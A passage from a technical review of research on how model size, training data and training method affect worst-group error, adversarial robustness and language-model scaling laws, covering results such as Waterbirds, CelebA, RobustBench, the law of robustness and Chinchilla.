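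The other way is to rely on the core numbers. Averaging 100 of them reduces the variance of the noise from 100 to 1, so for an example with y = +1 the average has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It falls below zero, and so points to the wrong label, about 16% of the time. That leaves about 476 of the 3,000 examples to memorize. (The figure of 476 is a calculation from the paper's settings and does not appear in the paper.)

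Relying on the spurious feature thus requires less memorization, and Sagawa and colleagues propose that this is why training favours it. A small model cannot memorize 300 examples, and the reweighted objective penalizes errors on them heavily, so the model has to use the core feature.

The count is rough because a real model can use both features at once, but it fits the results when the team changed the data. When they removed the information about *a* from the spurious numbers, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Large models also beat all the small ones when the minority was as big as the majority. Making the spurious numbers less noisy harmed large models but had no significant effect on small ones.

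The team proved a version of this for a linear model. Here each example has one core number, one spurious number and many numbers of pure noise. With enough noise numbers, no two examples have similar noise, so the model can correct its answer on one example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to its weights. This hardly affects any other example, but it makes the weight vector w longer. Among all the solutions that fit the data, training without a penalty on large weights ends up at the shortest one, once the solutions are put on a common scale. The squared lengths satisfy

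using only the spurious feature: ‖w‖² ≤ A + B · n_min

using only the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ C · n

where n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the number of all examples, and A, B and C are positive and depend on neither. If the minority is a small enough share of the data, the spurious solution is shorter. The full theorem gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds for a sufficiently large model. Its conditions are extreme, however, since at most one example in 2,001 may belong to the minority. It also assumes that the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues note that models may sometimes prefer a spurious feature for another reason, for example because it is simpler.

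The same analysis explains why reweighting stops working. Once a linear model classifies every example correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by scaling up the model's weights. Each example's loss then shrinks exponentially, and multiplying it by a fixed factor such as 52 soon makes no difference. Training a linear model with or without group weights leads to exactly the same classifier.

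A large model can therefore benefit from reweighting if something stops it from fitting every example. In their 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues did this by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by ending training early. With the best settings, a reweighted ResNet-50 had a worst-group error of 12.0% on Waterbirds and 16.7% on CelebA, compared with 36.3% and 52.2% for ordinary training. In the 2020 experiments, even with strong penalties, a small model still had the best result on CelebA, though larger models did better on Waterbirds.

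### Discarding data from the large groups

If the problem is that a model relying on the core feature has too many majority examples to memorize, removing some of those examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by randomly cutting every group to the size of the smallest one and then training in the ordinary way. This subsampling left only 3.4% of the CelebA images and 4.6% of the Waterbirds images.

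The effect of size reversed. With subsampled data, larger models had lower average error and lower worst-group error on both datasets. On CelebA, the trade-off looked like this:

| Model and training method | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary training on all data | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Small, reweighted, all data | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, subsampled data | 11.1% | 15.1% |

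Balancing the groups in the artificial dataset puts half of the examples in minority groups. A model that relied on the spurious feature would then have to memorize about half the data, while one that relied on the core feature would still have to memorize about 16%.

More training data is therefore not always better. If 10,000 majority examples are added to the original 3,000, a model that uses the spurious feature must still memorize about 300 examples, but one that uses the core feature must now memorize about 2,060, so relying on the spurious feature saves more memorization than before. Adding minority examples has the opposite effect. For a model that fits all its training data, the mix of groups can matter more than the total number of examples. Sanyal and colleagues found something similar with wrong labels, where a larger dataset also meant more examples to memorize.

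However, discarding data raised the large model's average error on CelebA from 4.6% to 11.1%. A developer who can collect more photographs of blond men has no reason to discard other photographs.

Subsampling does not always help, either. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) studied a classifier that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. It proved that subsampling helps this classifier if the data follow bell curves, but makes no difference if they are spread evenly over a fixed range. With bell curves, a larger group has more extreme examples in its tails, and these push the boundary towards the smaller group. Extra examples hardly move the boundary when the data are spread evenly, because there are no tails.

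*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that deep networks using reweighted data sometimes got worse over long training, while those using subsampled data were more stable. It also suggested that if a few hundred or a few thousand images are enough to do well on these benchmarks, the tasks may be too easy to show what the remaining data could contribute.

### Experiments in which larger models did no harm

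In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied the case where developers do not know the groups and so can't reweight or subsample by group. They used ordinary training and varied the depth and width of several convolutional networks and of BERT, a language model. They tested BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often appear when the two sentences contradict each other.

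Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of these experiments. Size made almost no difference when the networks started from random parameters. Among pre-trained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size again had little effect on CelebA. On Waterbirds, replacing a pre-trained ResNet-18 with a ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error by about 18%.

These results do not contradict those of 2020, because two conditions differ:

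- The training objective. The small models of Sagawa and colleagues did well because of reweighting, and larger ones lost that benefit. With ordinary training there is no such benefit to lose. The 2020 paper also reports ordinary training, which gave a worst-group error above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds whatever the size.
- The source of the extra parameters. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues added random features to the output of one frozen network, which gave the classifier no new information about birds. Pham and colleagues replaced the whole network with a larger one that had its own pre-training.

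Pham and colleagues also repeated the 2020 set-up with ordinary training. Worst-group error fell slightly or stayed level as the models grew, but on Waterbirds and the blond-hair task it remained close to 50%, so "no harm" here means that large models did about as badly as small ones. This result suggests that the training objective is the main reason for the different trends.

Pre-training may help because a better network extracts the core feature with less noise, which would leave fewer examples to memorize. Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation. They recommend larger pre-trained models when the groups are unknown, and training methods that use the groups when they are known.

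Some theory also favours larger models. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analysed random-feature models with ordinary training and showed that overparameterizing them always improved predictions for the minority. Unlike the groups in Waterbirds and CelebA, however, their two groups have the same distribution of inputs and differ in the rule that connects inputs to answers, so no spurious feature identifies the majority. The result also depends on the model, since more parameters made predictions for the minority worse in a plain linear model with little noise.

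### Vision-language models with up to 3.6 billion parameters

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) tested 194 public CLIP-style models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on CelebA and UrbanCars without further training. UrbanCars shows city and country cars with two misleading clues, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow.

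Across all the models, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. Large models often have better training data too, so the researchers also made 26 comparisons in which only size differed. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. But its worst-group accuracy was on average 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars.

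The UrbanCars average is weak evidence that size does harm, because the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Many comparisons also share a model, so they aren't independent. In one series of four models, worst-group error was 27%, 51%, 30% and 22%, from smallest to largest. The evidence that size doesn't reliably help is stronger. The 2020 explanation, that larger models memorize training examples, doesn't apply directly because these models weren't trained on CelebA or UrbanCars.

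The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.41 on the two datasets. Filtering the data also seemed to matter. Worst-group error on UrbanCars averaged 21% for models trained on one filtered collection of about 2 billion images and 46% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the averages do not hold architecture constant.

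### Generative classifiers

The classifiers so far learn P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, and can stop learning once any feature gives the right answer. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested models that learn P(x|y) instead: how probable the whole image is, given a label. Bayes' rule turns this into a classification:

P(y|x) ∝ P(x|y) · P(y)

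The image classifier uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a bird, the classifier adds random noise to the photograph and has the network predict that noise twice, once with the label "waterbird" and once with "landbird". It repeats this with 100 samples of noise and picks the label that gives the smaller average error.

The study, published in December 2025, compared these models with ordinary ResNets. None of the models received group labels. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, the study used satellite images (FMoW) and tissue slides (Camelyon17). In earlier tests on Camelyon17, equally accurate models had differed widely on slides from a new hospital.

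| Dataset | Average error on familiar data, ordinary | Same, generative | Error under shift, ordinary | Same, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 11.2% | 3.2% | 67.8% | 20.6% |
| CelebA (worst group) | 7.6% | 8.8% | 49.5% | 30.6% |
| FMoW (later years, worst region) | 48.9% | 37.2% | 72.5% | 64.2% |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 4.8% | 1.7% | 21.7% | 9.2% |

Making the ordinary classifier larger helped much less. Going from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-101 and then a ResNet-152 brought no improvement on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, the ResNet-101 did better than the ResNet-50, but the ResNet-152 brought no further improvement.

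This alone does not rule out size as the cause, because the diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 has 26 million. In a better-matched test, two transformers with the same architecture and number of parameters classified online comments as toxic or not. The worst-group error was 64.3% with ordinary training and 38.6% with generative training. However, the generative model had a higher average error, 20.2% against 8.6%.

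Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model still has to learn late in training. Once an ordinary classifier has learned to use the background, it gets most images right, so those images no longer change its parameters much. A generative model has to account for the bird as well as the background. In the experiment with comments, the training signal from majority examples quickly vanished for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one.

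The comparison on Waterbirds may overstate the diffusion model's advantage. The ordinary networks started from random parameters, and their worst-group error of 67.8% is far above the 40.0% of the pre-trained ResNet-50 from 2019. The diffusion model worked on images that a pre-trained network had compressed. When the team replaced this network with a simple linear method, worst-group error on Waterbirds rose from 20.6% to 38.3%, although error on Camelyon17 fell. The generative classifiers also stayed on the same trend line as ordinary ones on Waterbirds and FMoW, and showed signs of effective robustness only on the other datasets.

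Generative training does not always avoid spurious features. In a simulation, a simple generative classifier ignored the spurious feature when the core feature was reliable, but did worse than an ordinary classifier when the core feature was noisy. Larger generative models did better on FMoW and the comments, but on Camelyon17 a small model did better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size. Li and colleagues also say that classifying with these models takes an impractical amount of computation, because a diffusion model has to process each image many times for every possible label.

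## Images altered on purpose to cause errors

Security researchers use a stricter measure than worst-group error, in which an opponent makes the most harmful small change to each image. An image changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. Larger networks and more data improve robustness to these changes much more than they improve ordinary accuracy, which rarely happens with natural shifts.

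### Worst-case changes and adversarial training

To say what counts as a small change, researchers set a limit, ε. In the most common test on CIFAR-10, no colour value may change by more than 8 on its scale from 0 to 255. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared two kinds of error for a classifier f:

ordinary error = P[f(x) ≠ y]

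robust error = P[f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ within ε of x]

Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust error. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, estimates robust accuracy with a standard set of automated attacks. One conventionally trained network in the ranking correctly classifies 94.8% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 0.0% of them under attack.

In a natural shift, the new photographs come from a different source, but nobody has chosen them to fool a particular model, so a model can do well on average despite failing on rare inputs. An attacker searches for those inputs. But the attack is a milder test in how much it can change the image, because changing each colour value by at most 8 cannot turn a photograph into a sketch.

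The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images with their correct labels. Training then minimizes the worst-case loss:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of max_δ loss(θ; x + δ, y)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and δ for any permitted change. The most harmful change depends on the current parameters, so the program has to find new ones throughout training. In its usual form on CIFAR-10, this makes each training step about nine times as expensive, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

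### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require far more data, using an artificial problem with two classes. Each example consists of d numbers:

x = y · θ* + noise

Here y is +1 or −1, the entries of θ* are about 1 in size, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about d^(1/4), up to a constant. With d = 10,000, the noise is roughly ten times the signal in every entry.

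One example is still enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as weights, and classifies a new input by the sign of its weighted sum. The signal adds up to about d across the d entries, while the noise mostly cancels out. If the constant is small enough, the error is at most 1%.

An opponent can make d small changes add up instead of cancelling. Because the weights learned from one example are mostly noise, these changes can shift the sum by about ε · d · d^(1/4), which exceeds the signal unless ε is tiny. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The signal wins once ε · d^(1/4) / √n is below a constant, so the number of examples needed is about

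n ≈ ε² √d

For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore takes on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55. That figure only gives a sense of scale, since the theorem does not specify its constants and photographs do not follow the simple pattern it assumes.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. In this problem, a model trained on fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error close to one half, whatever its architecture or number of parameters. The proof needs only one change per class, and that change is the same for every classifier, so the result also covers a distribution shift that moves all images of a class in the same unfavourable direction.

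Architecture can matter when the data have a different structure. In a second artificial problem, every number is either +1 or −1, much like the nearly black-and-white pixels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a network that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 undoes any small change, so one example is again enough. In experiments on MNIST, adding this rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness.

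The gap between ordinary and robust learning can be much larger than √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a problem in which one tiny number in the input gives the label. The label also depends on the remaining numbers, which are large, but through an arbitrary rule that a learner would have to memorize case by case. For 50,000 training examples, the problem uses 22 large numbers, which have about 4.2 million combinations. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny number and always be right. But an opponent can erase that number, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, so no learner's average robust accuracy exceeds 51%.

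Some of the information that networks can use to classify CIFAR-10 images is faint. When Prach and Lampert kept only the directions that account for about 2% of the variation between images, a standard network still classified 85% of test images correctly. A network built to resist small changes classified only 9% correctly, about the same as guessing, because it can't rely on information that a small change can overwhelm.

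The shortage of data also leads to overfitting. In 2018, a network that Schmidt and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 could fit its training images even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack.

### The law of robustness

Those results concern data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number L for which

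|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. It limits how fast the output can change. Suppose a model gives +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the decision changes at 0. If L is 1, an opponent has to move a cat image that scores +1 by a distance of at least 1 to change the decision. If L is 28, a distance of 0.036 may be enough.

Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters, just as n equations have a solution with n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes many more. Let d be the number of dimensions of the input and p the number of parameters. Some of the variation in the labels must be noise, meaning that the inputs do not explain it. If the model's training error is clearly below this noise level, so that it has fitted some of the noise, then with high probability

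L ≥ about √(nd / p)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With p = n, the bound is √d, and it falls to a constant only when p reaches nd.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so nd is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million. The bound on L is about 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters, about 3 for one with 4.7 million and about 1 for one with 47 million.

The proof combines a fact about high-dimensional spaces with a count of the functions that a model can represent:

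1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs. This property is called isoperimetry, and Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs have it. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore cannot often equal +1 and also often equal −1. At least one of the two has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²).
2. Suppose the labels are random, with many of each kind. The probability that one particular function fits all n of them is then at most about exp(−nd/L²).
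3. A model with p parameters can represent many functions. If one rounds the parameters finely and ignores logarithmic factors, there are about exp(p) of them.
4. The probability that any of these functions fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which is the same as saying that L is at least about √(nd/p).

### Effective dimension and the limits of the law

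Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar and most random patterns of pixels do not look like a digit. The number of these ways is called the effective dimension, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with it in place of d. If the effective dimension of MNIST is between 15 and 150, smooth fitting would take roughly 1 to 10 million parameters instead of 47 million.

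Bubeck and Sellke compared this range with an earlier experiment on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% when networks reached roughly 200,000 parameters, and was about 95% at 3 million. The raw figure of 47 million is clearly too high as a practical requirement. The lower range is closer to the experimental results, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

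"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" suggested that robust models for ImageNet might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when adversarially trained networks had at most about a billion. This estimate depends heavily on the images' effective dimension (roughly, the number of independent ways they vary), which the paper took to be about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. The paper also mentions a published estimate of only about 40. Multiplying that by the paper's figure of 14 million images gives about 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had.

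According to the law, a model needs enough parameters to fit noisy training data smoothly, but having enough does not guarantee that it will do so or that it will classify new images correctly. Bubeck and Sellke give an example of a smooth fit that stores all n training examples, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and surrounds each with a smooth bump whose value at the centre is the correct label. This function fits the training data and changes slowly, but its output is zero for any new image that is not close to a stored one.

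Real networks can fail in the same way. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose layers keep the Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. One of them fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, even with changes much larger than the usual limit, but did far worse on test images. It had enough capacity for the available data but had not learned a rule that held for new images. More, Das and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does Order Matter* that a sufficiently smooth model that fits noisy labels must have a higher error under attack on new examples than on its training examples.

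The need for nd parameters also depends on the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without isoperimetry, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The law also does not apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise.

### Size, data and computation on CIFAR-10

Measurements support the idea that larger models are more robust, but not the specific figure of nd. RobustBench lists three networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), each trained with 100 million additional images from an image generator. The parameter counts are approximate.

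| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |

The largest network is 1.4 points more accurate than the smallest on ordinary images and 7.6 points more accurate under attack. But under natural shifts, larger models mostly stayed on the trend line.

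In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of size and data together. They adversarially trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Under this formula, increasing only N or only D eventually stops helping, because the other term remains. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

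With high-quality images, the best way to use more computation was to increase size and data at about the same rate. With the poorest images, it was better to use more of the computation for size. By this measure, the previous record-holding network, which had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%, was too large for its data. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6%. A bigger network trained with more computation set a new record of 73.7%.

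The scaling law also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated data. This is partly because some attacks change what an image shows. Three team members looked at the 2,629 altered test images that their best network had misclassified. The three often misclassified the images too, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right, the team estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Without the invalid images, the estimates were 96% for people and 79% for the network.

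The exact ceiling is uncertain because the sample was only three people from the research team and the fitted curve extends far beyond the data. The team estimated that reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as it used to train its best network. More computation alone would therefore be an impractical way to reach human accuracy, whatever the exact ceiling is.

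Prach and Lampert found a similar interaction between size and data in December 2024. They limited the total distance between the original and altered images, rather than the change in each colour value, and counted an image only if they could prove that no permitted change would alter the model's answer. On subsets of CIFAR-10, doubling the number of training images added about 5 points to this certified accuracy, with computation held constant. When they added up to a million generated images without enlarging the network, the gains eventually diminished. They suggest the lower quality of the generated images may be part of the reason.

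More computation on the same images helped much less. Architecture also mattered little. With long enough training, a multilayer perceptron did about as well as a convolutional network. The convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images, which are very useful for ordinary accuracy, did not help much here.

Size is a less reliable defence in language models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were not consistently more robust without specific safety training.

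### Results from 2025 and 2026

The CIFAR-10 record from 2024 still seems to stand. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first.

RobustBench lists a modified version of that network with an initial score of 75.3%, which fell to 73.1% under stronger attacks. For *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ranking in July 2026, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier. This does not show that progress has stopped, because someone may have done better without submitting a model.

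Bunzel mainly studied how much accuracy on unaltered images models lose through adversarial training. On average, the 98 models were 12.0 points less accurate on these images than the best standard model. Some of that gap comes from their older architectures. For the 41 models with a published result for the same architecture without adversarial training, the average loss was 7.9 points. The ten most robust models were closer to the best standard model, at 5.9 points behind.

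### Robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts

A network that withstands attacks is not necessarily better on new kinds of photographs. In 2020 tests by Taori and colleagues, techniques that worked against artificial changes gave little or no consistent improvement on natural ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found that, within the same architecture, models that were more robust to attacks were less robust to natural changes. Pre-training on more data clearly improved robustness to natural changes.

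*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training can do particular harm when the training data contain a spurious feature, but also identifies conditions in which it helps. A plausible reason for the harm is that a spurious feature can be harder to erase than the relevant one. In Waterbirds, for instance, the background covers much of the image, while the details that distinguish two birds may be faint. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports a benefit.

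Adversarially trained models also resist attacks less well on images that differ from their training data. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 such models by attacking them on shifted images, including newly collected photographs and images with fog or noise. In the paper's main comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell from 70.7% on familiar images to 44.4% on shifted ones, and the least robust model's fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The more robust model lost more percentage points but a smaller share of its original accuracy under attack.

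Across the models, robust accuracy on shifted images rose linearly with robust accuracy on familiar images, much as ordinary accuracy does without an attack. Larger models and extra data gave little or no improvement in robust accuracy on shifted images beyond what this linear relationship predicted. They can therefore raise robust accuracy on both kinds of images without reducing the additional loss that the shift causes.

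Size looked more helpful in a study of visible alterations that did not target a particular model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on images with geometric masks, noise, changed styles and other alterations. It measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly. This rate was 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training images. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures do not separate the effect of size from the effect of data. The kind of data mattered too. The best model, trained on a carefully selected collection, did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

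## Language models trained from scratch on different texts

In the image experiments, the kind of training data usually affected robustness more than architecture or size did. Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train the same network from scratch on several collections of text and compare the resulting models' errors on every collection. But the results also depend on how much text each model is trained on, and large and small models need different amounts.

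A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by giving every possible token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

### How much text a model needs

A larger model needs less text to reach a given loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed this for transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted the formula

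L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training collection, and the other letters are fitted constants. With their values, a model with 100 million parameters reaches a loss of about 2.79 on 10 billion tokens. A model with a billion parameters needs only about 1 billion tokens to get there.

This does not mean that a developer with more computing power should spend nearly all of it on size. Training takes about

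C = 6ND

arithmetic operations, where D now counts every token the model processes, including repeats. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A larger model therefore needs fewer tokens but does more work on each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly treats the saving in text and the best division of a computing budget as separate questions.

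Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing power to make the model larger. By their formulas, a model trained with ten times the computing power should be 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found instead that model size and the amount of text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 for ten times the computing power.

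They blamed the difference partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally falls during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning rate schedule for every model, regardless of how much text it was trained on. A model's loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be if the schedule ended at that point, so short training looked worse than it was. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller.

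The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues has the form that Bartoldson and colleagues later used for images under attack:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

For text, E reflects the unpredictability of language itself, and the other two terms again shrink as size and training increase. With a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in size would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in text, which means that

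αA / N^α = βB / D^β

If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) for any compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives α = 0.35 and B = 2.85A as values that produce the well-known ratio of 20. At that ratio, a model with 420 million parameters should train on 8.4 billion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^19 operations.

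Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the exam-style questions in the MMLU benchmark, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Because it is smaller, Chinchilla also takes less computation to run.

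The figure of 20 tokens per parameter can vary with the quality of the training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the result, cites later work in which better text required fewer tokens per parameter.

### When text runs short

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. Good text is limited, so developers often let a model read the same text several times. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes through the data. Repeated text still helped, but it also led to overfitting, which was worse for larger models and smaller collections. The simplest version of their law adds a penalty to the Chinchilla formula:

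penalty = P · R · N / U

where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P is a fitted constant.

The penalty grows with model size, but the new law often gives a larger model than the Chinchilla formula does, because a larger model uses up the available operations in fewer passes. With 500 million different tokens and the 2 × 10^19 operations from the earlier example, the Chinchilla formula gives 700 million parameters and ten passes, while the full version of the new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. By the simple formula, this lowers the penalty from 12.6P to 8.8P. When Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, the larger one had a loss of about 2.88 and the smaller one about 3.02.

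In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to train smaller models for more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla formula, which the earlier study had taken from other experiments. When the constants were fitted to the earlier study's own training runs, the two analyses agreed.

Overfitting also depends on the training method. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero during training, like the penalty in ridge regression. Using ten times the usual weight decay cut P by about 70%, but made models slightly worse when all the text was new.

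Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. For a model with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens, stronger weight decay and other adjusted settings reduced the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Also training the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

Xu and colleagues also found that cutting the number of different training tokens from 400 million to 100 million raised loss more for larger models. Under the Chinchilla formula, the increase should be the same for every model, because size and data contribute separately to loss. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had seen the same pattern in vision transformers, where the largest models gained the most from additional images. A larger model can therefore learn more from each token and still benefit more from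 extra text.

### A separate curve for each training text

These laws describe loss on text like the training text. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and a general collection of web pages. Loss on these other texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, so both losses fell together as the models grew. Loss on the other texts depended almost entirely on loss on text like the training text, regardless of how long a model was trained or how many layers it had. This is similar to the linear trend in image classifiers.

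Those models had all learned from the same collection, so they could not show what a different one would change. Several of the researchers who had removed drawings from CLIP's training data took up this question with language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. For each training set-up, they plotted the checkpoints' losses on one dataset against their losses on another and fitted a shifted power law:

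L_y = K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

- L_x and L_y are the losses of the same checkpoint on datasets x and y.
- E_x and E_y are the lowest losses on x and y that any amount of additional size and training on the same text could achieve.
- K and κ are fitted constants that determine the slope and the bend of the curve.

If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line with slope K. Under the formula, any change that lowers the loss on x by 0.1 then lowers the loss on y by 0.1K, whether that change is more parameters or longer training.

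The team then changed one part of the set-up at a time, trained new models from scratch and checked whether they fell on the old curve. As with the trend line for images, a change could move models along the curve without moving them off it. The team measured the distance between two curves as the area between them, and expressed losses per byte of text so that models that split text into tokens differently could be compared.

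| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training text | 0.22 |
| Architecture (Llama or Mamba) | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length (how many tokens the model can draw on at once) | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | 0.01 |

Changing the training text moved the curve about eleven times as far as changing the model's architecture or size did. Even removing duplicates from a collection of texts moved the curve slightly.

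### Llama and Mamba trained on the same texts

Llama is a transformer and Mamba is a state-space model, so they handle earlier text in very different ways. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained both on three collections: FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational content; C4, a cleaned collection of general web pages; and a version of the Pile, a mixture that includes scientific papers and legal documents. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens, close to the Chinchilla ratio. The last column shows the average loss on the correct answers to questions from five benchmarks, so a lower number means the model assigned those answers higher probability.

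| Training text | Architecture | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Average loss on five texts | Average loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
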